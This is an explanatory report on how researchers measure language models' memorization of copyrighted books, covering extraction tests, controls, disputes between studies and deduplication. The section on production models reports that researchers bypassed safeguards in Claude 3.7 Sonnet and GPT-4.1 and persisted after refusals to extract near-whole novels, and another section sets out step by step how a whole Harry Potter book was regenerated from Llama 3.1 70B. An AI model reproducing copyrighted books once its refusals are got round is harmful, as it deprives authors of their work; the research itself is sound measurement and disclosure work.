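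The measure relies on the fact that a compression program can use a model's predictions to store a text, and needs fewer bits when the predictions are better. If the model gives the text probability p, the program needs about log₂(1/p) bits. A text with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a text with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten.

Morris and colleagues compare the model under test with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of language. What they call unintended memorization is roughly

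log₂(1/p_ref) − log₂(1/p_best)

where p_ref is the probability the reference model gives the text, and p_best is the higher of the two models' probabilities. If the reference model needs 200 bits for a paragraph and the tested model needs 50, the tested model has memorized 150 bits of it. If the tested model needs 210 bits, the answer is zero. In the arithmetic example both models would predict the answer well, so little or nothing would count as memorized.

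Adding up the bits for each text gives a lower bound on what the model has memorized about the whole dataset. Morris and colleagues use such totals to estimate how much a model of a given size can memorize. But the number of bits doesn't show whether anyone could recover the text. A model could save 150 bits by predicting every word of a long chapter slightly better than the reference model does, yet be unable to reproduce a sentence of it.

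The result also depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on much more data, including everything the tested model had seen. If the reference model has itself memorized a novel, it can encode it in few bits, and the tested model's measured memorization of the novel will be small or zero.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. The usual method calculates the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. If the loss is below a chosen cutoff, the tester guesses that the model was trained on the text.

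This differs from measuring memorization, although both use the probabilities a model assigns to a text. A model can predict a text slightly better because it was trained on it and still be unable to reproduce any of it. In some experiments, Morris and colleagues identified training passages with a score of 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant no errors, while the extraction rate for 32-token prefixes was zero.

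Extracting a text from a model does show that the text was in its training data. Ahmed and colleagues quote the books study by Cooper and his coauthors, which says that extraction shows memorization and that "memorization implies membership". A model can't memorize a text it wasn't trained on. But failure to extract a text is not evidence that the developer left it out, since models don't memorize most of their training data.

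Even successful extraction doesn't show which file the words came from. In the books study, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced a few passages, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Coates quotes both, but Phi 4 had probably learned them from other sources.

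Loss-based membership inference also gets harder as the training data grows. Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted a curve to the results, and predicted that the method would do no better than guessing for an average passage on any contemporary language model. It may still work for unusual or often-repeated texts. But membership only concerns whether the developer made a training copy, so an author who wants to show that the model contains their book has to measure memorization.

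### What each method requires

All of these methods require a copy of the text being tested. The other access they need varies, and the table lists the minimum for each. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also get its token probabilities and text output.

| Access needed | Method | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Near-verbatim recall | Share of a book's words found in long matching blocks | Text that the chatbot refuses to produce or gives out of order |
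| Text output, with greedy decoding | Discoverable extraction | Yes or no for each passage | Near-matches, and text that follows a less probable token |
| Token probabilities | Extraction probability | Chance of producing the exact suffix | Near-matches |
| Token probabilities | Coverage | Share of a book inside extractable suffixes | Whether the pieces would come out as continuous text |
| Token probabilities, plus a reference model | Memorization in bits | Information about a text beyond general patterns | Whether anyone could recover the text |
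| Token probabilities | Loss-based membership inference | A guess at whether the text was in the training data | Whether the model memorized it |
| Weights, in practice | Near-verbatim extraction with beam search | Lower bound on the chance of a near-match | Near-matches that the search drops, and paraphrases |
| Training data, and the means to train many models | Counterfactual memorization | Change in accuracy from including the text | Text with many other copies in the data |

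## When does a match prove that a model memorized a text?

Most tests of memorization end with a match between words a model has written and words in a book. To conclude that the model memorized the book's text, one has to rule out other explanations. The words might be so predictable that any good model would write them, or the prompt might have supplied them. The model might also have memorized them from somewhere else, such as a website that quotes the book.

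Chance and predictability aren't plausible explanations for a match on a long and unusual passage, but it is hard to decide how long and how unusual the passage has to be.

### Prompts that give away the answer

A chatbot can repeat the first sentence of *Harry Potter* when a user includes it in the prompt, whether or not it has memorized the book. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data and 3,000 from after its training ended. It repeated 70.1 percent of the first group exactly and 70.6 percent of the second. Someone who had tested only the first group could have mistaken copying from the prompt for memorization.

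The same mistake can occur with more serious methods. Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model has memorized a sentence if a computer search can find a shorter prompt, often gibberish, that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version of this test, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. But they also got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several words from the remark. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but passing this test doesn't show that it did.

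Standard extraction tests also give the model real text, a prefix, and check whether it produces the suffix that follows. The prefix doesn't contain the suffix, but a longer prefix might still help the model guess it. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 as a baseline because it wasn't trained on the dataset they were testing. GPT-2 was nearly twice as accurate with 950-token prefixes as with 50-token ones. So when a longer prefix leads a model to reproduce more text, some of the increase may not come from memorizing that dataset.

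In the books study, Cooper and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 70B prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens from *Great Big Beautiful Life*, an Emily Henry novel published after the model's training. At every prefix length, they could extract nothing from the novel except the copyright notice. They also could not extract one stretch of about 45,000 characters from *We Were Eight Years in Power* at any of these lengths, even though that book was in the training data. This is evidence against Cowen's toothpick argument, since a sufficiently detailed prompt does not produce just any text.

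### Why researchers ask for 50 tokens

The usual minimum for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), for example, searched the output of nine open models for 50-token sequences that also occurred in a large reference dataset. A minimum length is especially important in such a search because almost any short phrase will appear somewhere in a large enough dataset.

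A longer match is much less likely to be a coincidence, because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. Suppose a model gives each token of a predictable passage a probability of 80 percent. It would reproduce the next 10 tokens about 11 percent of the time, but the next 50 only about 0.0014 percent of the time.

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training. They used greedy decoding with 50-token prefixes. When they asked for only ten more tokens, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions would be expected without memorization. When they asked for 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent for the training passages and 0.04 percent for the later ones. Even the 0.04 percent is too high, because it came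 from a single match with text that had probably been in the training data after all.

The short test therefore gives a higher number but weaker evidence. The extraction probability needed to distinguish a training passage from unseen text at a low false-positive rate was above 95 percent for a ten-token suffix and below 0.001 percent for a 50-token suffix. With false positives limited to about 0.1 percent and subtracted from the result, the 50-token test identified 2.64 percent of the training passages as memorized, and the ten-token test only 1.06 percent.

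A match of 50 tokens can still be misleading if the text is repetitive. A model prompted with "I love you" several times will probably repeat it, and Cooper and colleagues found informally that Llama 3.1 70B also repeats the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope". Lists of numbers have the same problem. In the books study, the problem mostly affected page numbers and chapter indices, which Cooper and colleagues excluded from their claims about creative expression.

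### Negative controls

A negative control runs the same test on text the model can't have memorized, so any success is a false positive. Hayes and colleagues did this on a small scale with Pythia 2.8B, comparing Enron emails from its training data with spam emails that were not in it. In the setting most likely to produce false positives, which allowed a very large number of tries, they could generate more than 5 percent of the Enron passages but less than 1 percent of the spam.

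Cooper and colleagues ran more than 300 control experiments in the books study. Some tested the same books on a different model, Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. Others tested the original models on four books from 2025, after all 14 models had been trained. They found no text unique to those four books that reached their threshold of 0.1 percent.

With longer prefixes, Llama 3.1 70B gave only one of about 62,000 passages in *Great Big Beautiful Life* a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁴ percent (one in ten quadrillion), which is 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the threshold almost certainly makes them undercount memorization, which they prefer to overcounting it.

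But new books can quote older text. Sarah Wynn-Williams's *Careless People*, a 2025 memoir about Facebook, takes its title from a line in *The Great Gatsby* and quotes the line at the front. Llama 3.1 70B completed the quotation with a probability of 2.8 percent. The book also quotes a 2016 post by Mark Zuckerberg about a rocket explosion, which Llama 1 65B completed with a probability of 13.5 percent. Both texts were widely available before the models were trained, so these are probably real cases of memorization, found in a book used as a control. Cooper and colleagues had to check such matches by hand.

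### Setting the threshold from the controls

A tester can also use unseen text to choose the threshold. Suppose the tester scores 999 unseen passages as controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The tester would then say that the model memorized another passage only if that passage scored higher than the tenth-highest control. If the passage were also unseen, and otherwise similar to the controls, its score would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it would pass at most 1 percent of the time.

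This method, which Cooper and colleagues call a conformal test, limits the error rate for each passage. Someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a 1 percent error rate should still expect up to about 50 false claims of memorization. A passage that fails the test might still be memorized, since another prompt could bring it out.

For individual books, Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They paired each book with a later one by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), and set the threshold at the highest score in the later book. They first had to remove text that the model could have memorized from elsewhere, such as the repeated quotations from *The Raven* in *Sunrise on the Reaping*.

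For Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, equivalent to an average probability of about 29 to 38 percent for each of 50 tokens. The equivalent for the books study's threshold is 87 percent. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* had only one passage above its threshold, although the book was in the training data. So the method doesn't find memorization in every book by an author whose style the model can predict.

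Testers can't always find a new text that closely resembles the one being tested. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a tester studying Sherlock Holmes stories would have to use recent mysteries by other writers, and the result would be less precise.

These comparisons also help answer the objection from Morris and colleagues that a model can complete text it hasn't memorized. A model that can do arithmetic would score well on new sums too, so the sums in its training data would not stand out. Cooper and colleagues add that Morris and colleagues did not remove near-copies of the training data from the text they treated as unseen. Some of the apparent counterexamples could therefore be memorization.

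### Matches with text from other sources

Besides the quotations in Coates's book, Phi 4 had memorized some of the tested authors' own sentences. Cooper and colleagues extracted passages of *Harry Potter* from the model and found each one on at least three web pages. The passages they extracted from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* were all on sites such as Goodreads, where readers post quotations.

Where the model got a passage matters more for some legal claims than for others. Rowling's sentences are her expression whatever their source, so extracting them still contradicts the content claim, but it is poor evidence that the developer copied her book. A modern author who quotes a Bible verse has no claim to its words, so counting them would exaggerate how much of the author's own writing the model contains.

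For models with undisclosed training data, Cooper and colleagues claim only that particular passages were in the data, not whole books. The source of a match can be uncertain even when the dataset is public. Carlini and colleagues prompted models with passages that occurred 100 times in the training data. About 33 percent of the outputs appeared somewhere in the dataset, but only about 16 percent were the continuation they were looking for.

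### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported that three leading models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, could reproduce up to 85–90 percent of some copyrighted books after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The researchers gave the fine-tuned models summaries of passages from 81 books that were not in that set and collected 100 outputs for each passage. The percentage is the share of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five words matching any of the outputs.

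In September, Cooper (2026) called this procedure invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper, lead author of the books study, had raised some concerns privately before publication, but went public because current and prospective plaintiffs had been asking about the paper and wanted to cite it in copyright suits.

One objection is that five words are too few to prove memorization, since a model might write "two cups on the table" without having memorized any particular book. The risk of such chance matches grows with the number of outputs, and a hundred outputs per passage total roughly a hundred times the length of the book. A phrase that matches once also counts everywhere it occurs in the book. Cooper points out that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage of 20 to 51 percent, although no output matched more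 than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was supposed to reproduce.

The summaries could also have leaked the answer. In Cooper's made-up example, a summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam, who decide to go down to the marsh. A model could easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of the book. Liu and colleagues removed matching text if the same five-word run was in the prompt, but that filter would not catch this case.

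Liu and colleagues could have tested for both problems by running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, but they did not. They fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories instead of real books and described the result as near-zero extraction, although GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* in that experiment was 19.4 percent. Cooper objects that they can't treat 19.4 percent as almost nothing in a control while counting it as nearly a fifth of a book in the main results.

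The 19.4 percent isn't a pure false-positive rate either, because GPT-4o may have memorized parts of *The Handmaid's Tale* in its original training. Before any fine-tuning, its coverage of the novel was 6.3 percent. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories tripled that coverage, but the longest match in a single output stayed at 18 words. Coverage can therefore rise a lot without any increase in the longest match, which is the best evidence of memorization.

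A November 2026 version of the paper contains some of the information that Cooper had found missing. It breaks down the covered words by the longest match that includes them:

| Length of match | Fine-tuned on a different author | Fine-tuned on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |
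| Average coverage of a book | 48.5% | 35.2% |

The breakdown mostly supports Cooper's objection about length. Counting only matches of at least 50 words would reduce average coverage from 48.5 percent to roughly 3 percent, and from 35.2 percent to less than 1 percent. But such matches cover 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* with GPT-4o, and 44 percent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. The claim that a model memorized most of a book is therefore sound for *Coraline*, but the coverage figures don't establish it for a typical book in the study.

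To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, Liu and colleagues also compared books with outputs generated for unrelated books, and found average coverage of 11.1 percent. This suggests that common phrases explain only part of their main results. The comparison doesn't test for leakage, though, because a summary of one novel can't reveal the wording of another.

To test for leakage, they checked whether summaries that shared more with the original passage led to longer matches. They found almost no correlation across 73,170 combinations of passage and model. But they used only the longest match for each passage, and Cooper had not attributed the long matches to leakage. The analysis therefore reveals little about the matches of five to nine words that make up most of the coverage. The November version still has no test on books published after training.

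Both sides accept the long matches. The longest in a single output was over 460 words, and DeepSeek V3.1 produced more than 400 consecutive words of an essay from Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*. Cooper calls such results genuine extraction and says that assembling even 200 matching words from a summary would be effectively impossible. Since the tested books weren't in the fine-tuning data, the models must have memorized this text in earlier training. These matches alone contradict the claim that the models contain no protected expression.

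It is less certain that the developers trained on complete copies of the books. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest matches from each book. About 90 percent of the matches over 150 words were absent, but that fell to about 13 percent when the search ignored capitalization and punctuation. Of the 81 books, 80 were in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. Training on whole books is therefore plausible, but this evidence doesn't show that it happened for any particular title.

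The paper also suggests that readers could use such outputs instead of buying the books. Cooper estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or around $140 per book. For most of the books, that would buy scattered fragments mixed with other text, and the reader would need a copy of the book to pick out the fragments and put them in order.

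## How much of particular books can be extracted from language models?

Meta trained its open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B on both *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. The model can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*. Kadrey is the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit over Meta's training, so the difference could matter in court.

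Both results come from a study by Cooper and colleagues, who measured how much of 200 books each of 14 open-weight models had memorized. Ahmed and colleagues later tried to extract 13 books from four production models, which have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew 100 at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including works by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs, popular novels and some obscure titles. They included popular books because they suspected that models had memorized more of them. We therefore can't use their results to estimate what share of the books in Books3 a model has memorized.

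Ten of the models (nine versions of Llama, plus Pythia 12B) had Books3 in their training data. The developers of DeepSeek V1 67B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B have not disclosed whether they used it. Phi 4 served mainly as a control.

The results below are coverage figures, the share of a book inside passages that the model would reproduce at least once in 1,000 tries on average. For Llama 3.1 70B, the 200 books divide as follows:

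| Coverage by Llama 3.1 70B | Number of books |
|---|---|
| Under 2% | 126 |
| 2–10% | 33 |
| 10–50% | 26 |
| Over 50% | 15 |

Nine of the 15 books with coverage over 50 percent are still under copyright in the United States. They are four *Harry Potter* novels, *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *Waiting for Godot*. The other six, which include *Pride and Prejudice* and *Ulysses*, are in the public domain.

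Llama 3 70B had coverage over 50 percent for the same 15 books, but no other model reached that level for more than five. Pythia 12B didn't get above 4.1 percent for any book, although its developers also trained it on Books3. The next table compares six of the models on eight books.

| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Gemma 2 27B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
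| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 34.8% | 58.2% | 12.0% | 21.5% | 0.4% |
| *1984* | 81.2% | 67.3% | 30.6% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 1.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 68.7% | 19.8% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| *Twilight* | 5.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
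| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The 81.2 percent figure for *1984* is too low because the Books3 file includes a foreword and an appendix that Llama 3.1 70B has not memorized. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the model has memorized the whole novel. Much of the novel is also easy to extract. For passages covering 54 percent of the file, the model would produce the exact suffix at least once in four tries on average.

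The figure for *Sandman Slim*, by contrast, may overstate how much of Kadrey's writing Llama memorized. Even Phi 4, the control, scored 0.25 percent on the same book, so much of Llama's 0.43 percent is probably boilerplate, such as the copyright notice.

A score of a few percent is harder to interpret, because it may come from quotations on websites. The seven largest models all memorized the same two passages in *Beloved*, and both contain famous lines.

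A low score also doesn't prove that a model has memorized little of a book, because the test uses short prefixes and a strict threshold. Llama 3.1 70B scored 10.1 percent for *The Da Vinci Code*, but *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* found 68.5 percent with a lower threshold.

### A whole novel from its opening words

To find out whether a model could produce a book without real text to prompt each passage, Cooper and colleagues tried to generate *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run:

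1. They gave the model the opening characters of the first chapter, "Mr. and Mrs. D".
2. Their program used beam search, following eight probable continuations at once, to write the next 50 tokens.
3. It added those tokens to the prompt and repeated the process.
4. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest 50 tokens each time it added 50 new ones.

The book is roughly 100,000 tokens long, so this takes about 2,000 rounds. After about 60 rounds the opening words had dropped out of the prompt, and from then on the model was continuing its own output. The researchers gave it one other kind of help: because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, the program inserted a heading such as "CHAPTER THREE" to start the next one.

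The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a measure of similarity where 1 means a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and the marking of italics. The model sometimes wrote "Mom" where the Books3 edition has "Mum", and it occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search involves no random choices, so the same settings produce the same text every time. The researchers had tried only a handful of settings, using about 100 lines of ordinary code.

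The content claim is hard to defend for this model and this book. The researchers supplied three words, a letter and some chapter numbers, so the rest of the novel must have come from the weights.

But *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* had the highest coverage of all 200 books, and Cooper and colleagues call the result an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. They also doubt that many people would copy a novel this way, since there are easier ways to pirate one.

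### Thirteen books and four production models

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the safeguards on production models prevent this kind of extraction, as many people had assumed. They tested four models between mid-August and mid-September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

Researchers who tried to extract books from four commercial models mostly chose books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized heavily. They usually supplied only a sentence or two of the opening before asking for more. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked directly.

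The table gives near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words found in long matching blocks. A dash means the researchers did not get past the opening or did not continue.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | – | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
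| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 3.9% | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | – | 0% | 0% |
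| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | – | 0.1% | 0% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Those in its summary are slightly higher for the first *Harry Potter* book, at 95.8 percent for Claude, 76.8 for Gemini, 70.3 for Grok and 4.0 for GPT-4.1. The thirteenth book, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, is missing from the table because none of the four models continued its opening correctly. All four also failed on the negative control, a novel published in July 2025, after their training.

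Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of four books, two of which, *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, are under copyright in the United States. Other attempts usually extracted little text. Only 11 of the 45 results in the table are above 10 percent, even though the researchers had mostly picked books they expected to be able to extract.

A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but by then it had reproduced about 3,200 words, including an 821-word near-verbatim passage. Gemini's longest passage from the same book was 9,070 words.

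Recall doesn't measure how much other text the model wrote. About 97 percent of the words in Claude's *Harry Potter* output matched the book, so someone could have read it more or less as a novel. But Claude wrote about 167,000 words to reproduce 70 percent of *The Hobbit*, and only 40 percent of those words counted as matches. In the *Game of Thrones* run, Grok wrote 251,000 words, of which 3,700 matched. A reader without a copy of the book would have had no reliable way to pick out those 3,700.

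Some of the unmatched text was repeated or out-of-order material from the book, which the measure does not count. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that much of the rest used the book's characters, plot and themes. Copyright can also protect some of these elements, but they did not measure this kind of copying.

### What the extraction cost

The requests for more text cost about $120 for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with Claude, $8.16 with Grok, $2.44 with Gemini and $1.37 with GPT-4.1. Attempts that extracted little text sometimes cost more. Ahmed and colleagues spent $189 to get 2 percent of *Beloved* from Claude, and $168 to get 2.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* from Grok.

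Extracting the novel from Claude cost $120, far more than a paperback. Extracting it from Gemini cost $2.44, less than most paperbacks, but this produced only about three-quarters of the novel, and a fifth of the output didn't match the book. The researchers also tried many settings before they found that one, and all their Gemini runs on the book cost $171 in total. Someone who already knew the right settings would not have to pay for that search.

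### How far the production results go

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the four models. They tuned the settings separately for each one, and most of the figures come from a single run. Claude's high scores therefore don't show that it memorized more than the others.

The low scores are just as hard to compare, because a run could end early for reasons unrelated to memorization. Gemini's zero for *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* comes from a run that produced only 6,300 words, while the book has 198,000. When the researchers restarted GPT-4.1 at each chapter and persisted after refusals, they recovered more text than in the main experiment. In an early trial on the ChatGPT website, they obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not reliably get through OpenAI's programming interface. The figures are best read as lower bounds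 on what each model had memorized.

Companies can also change or withdraw a production model, which makes these experiments difficult to repeat. The researchers notified the four companies on September 9, 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

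### Why averages say little about a particular book

Companies facing copyright suits often cite low average extraction rates and call memorization a rare bug. These averages can be accurate without showing how much of a particular book a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate for random Books3 passages is about 0.6 percent, but the model has memorized nearly all of *1984*.

An average over books, like an average over passages, hides how much books differ. For Llama 3.1 70B, mean coverage of the 200 books is about 11 percent, but the median is about 1.2 percent, because a few very high scores pull up the mean. The mean is far below the coverage of Rowling's book and far above that of Kadrey's.

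A book's fame also doesn't reliably predict how much of it can be extracted. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage is 76 percent for *Ulysses* and 71 percent for *Waiting for Godot*, but under 3 percent for *Gone Girl* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Many books with high coverage are popular, and repetition in the training data probably explains part of this pattern, but many bestsellers have low coverage.

An author also can't safely generalize from one of their books to another. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage is 27.7 percent for Roald Dahl's *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and 3.4 percent for his *James and the Giant Peach*. Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff in the suit against Meta, has three books in the sample, with coverage of 14.3 percent for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9 percent for *The Water Dancer* and zero for *The Beautiful Struggle*. This variation is one reason Cooper and colleagues doubt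 that authors can bring memorization claims as a class.

Results for one model don't transfer well to another either. Llama 1 65B covers nearly twice as much of *1984* as of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, while Qwen 2.5 72B covers more of *Harry Potter*. Larger models usually memorize more, but a single book can be an exception. If one counts only passages that a model would produce at least half the time, Pythia 12B covers 0.26 percent of *Sandman Slim* and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B covers only 0.12 percent, though both figures are tiny.

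The *Harry Potter* result is therefore no evidence that Llama 3.1 70B contains a substantial part of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, and Meta could fairly point to the low coverage of his book. That low coverage would not answer a claim about *Harry Potter*.

### Newer models and other kinds of work

The two studies tested only models released in 2025 or earlier, so their figures don't show how much the current models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI have memorized. Cooper and colleagues found that newer Llama models typically memorized more of particular books than older ones of similar size, but Meta or other companies may since have changed how they train their models.

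The disputed fine-tuning experiments by Liu and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they too used older models. Cooper, a critic of the experiments, still considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization in leading models. If so, a production model that reproduces very little text under ordinary prompting could still have memorized a great deal.

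Both studies also tested only books, so they provide no rates for news articles, song lyrics or computer code. Some of the methods would need changing for shorter works. A model could reproduce a 90-word song perfectly but score zero for near-verbatim recall, because that measure discards blocks of fewer than 100 matching words.

Cooper describes a 2024 experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had learned in its earlier training. The experiment shows that the model had memorized some news text, but not what share of the newspaper's articles it could reproduce.

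## How do model size, repetition and deduplication affect memorization?

Larger models usually memorize more than smaller ones, and text that appears many times in the training data is much easier to extract than text that appears once. Developers have some control over both factors because they choose a model's size and prepare its data, but nobody can predict exactly which books a model will memorize.

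### Early results on size and repetition

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues established these patterns by testing four GPT-Neo models, which are small by today's standards at 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. Because a random sample of the Pile would contain few heavily repeated passages, they assembled about 500,000 passages with a wide range of repeat counts and ran the greedy extraction test on each.

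When the number of parameters rose tenfold, the share of passages the model reproduced rose by 19 percentage points, or about 6 points for each doubling. Larger models' better general prediction of English doesn't explain the increase. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did hardly better than smaller ones.

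Repetition had a similar effect. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the extractable share by roughly the same amount, so going from 10 copies to 20 raised it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Lengthening the prefix from 50 to 450 tokens raised the largest model's share from 33 to 65 percent.

These percentages are high because Carlini and his coauthors chose so many repeated passages. In a random sample, the smallest model completed 4 percent of passages after a very long prefix, and the largest, which was 48 times as large, completed only 7 percent.

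Model size is also a poor predictor of memorization across model families. Meta trained its OPT models on data that overlapped with the Pile, but it had deduplicated the data and changed the mix of sources. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model is about 500 times larger than the smallest GPT-Neo model, yet it memorized a smaller share of the Pile. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the deduplication or the different mix was responsible.

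*Shared Path* (2025) found a similar pattern in multilingual models, where the extraction rate rose from 0.32 percent for a model with 1.3 billion parameters to 1.56 percent for one with 13 billion. But the largest mT5 model in the comparison, which has a different design, memorized less than a smaller one. The test required the models to produce only 15 tokens, so some of these matches may have occurred by chance.

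### What deduplication achieves

Web data contains a lot of repeated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. C4's creators had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs.

Lee and her coauthors built two tools. One sorts the text from every starting point in the dataset alphabetically, which puts identical passages next to each other, and then removes exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. The other compares the short word sequences in whole documents and removes documents that nearly match another. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of C4, generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt, and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token copy of training text.

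| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-identical documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated 50-token passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication cut copying roughly tenfold in most of these comparisons and did not make the models worse at predicting new text. However, Lee and colleagues point out that a credit line often repeats along with the text it belongs to, so removing repeats could delete the attribution and leave the content.

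Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. They also generated a million texts from each of two models that Lee and her coauthors had trained. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, while the model trained without repeated passages reproduced 68,090, about one-twentieth as many.

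Training on a dataset several times has a similar effect to repeating text within it. In one model, doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled how often it output training text. A developer who deduplicates a dataset can therefore lose some of the benefit by training on it several times.

Deduplication also worked less well on the most repeated text. When Carlini and colleagues tested the C4 models with prompts, removing repeated passages cut the extraction rate from 3.6 to 1.2 percent for text that had occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data. It made no difference for text that had occurred more than about 100 times. They suspected that many slightly different copies had survived.

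### Near-copies also count

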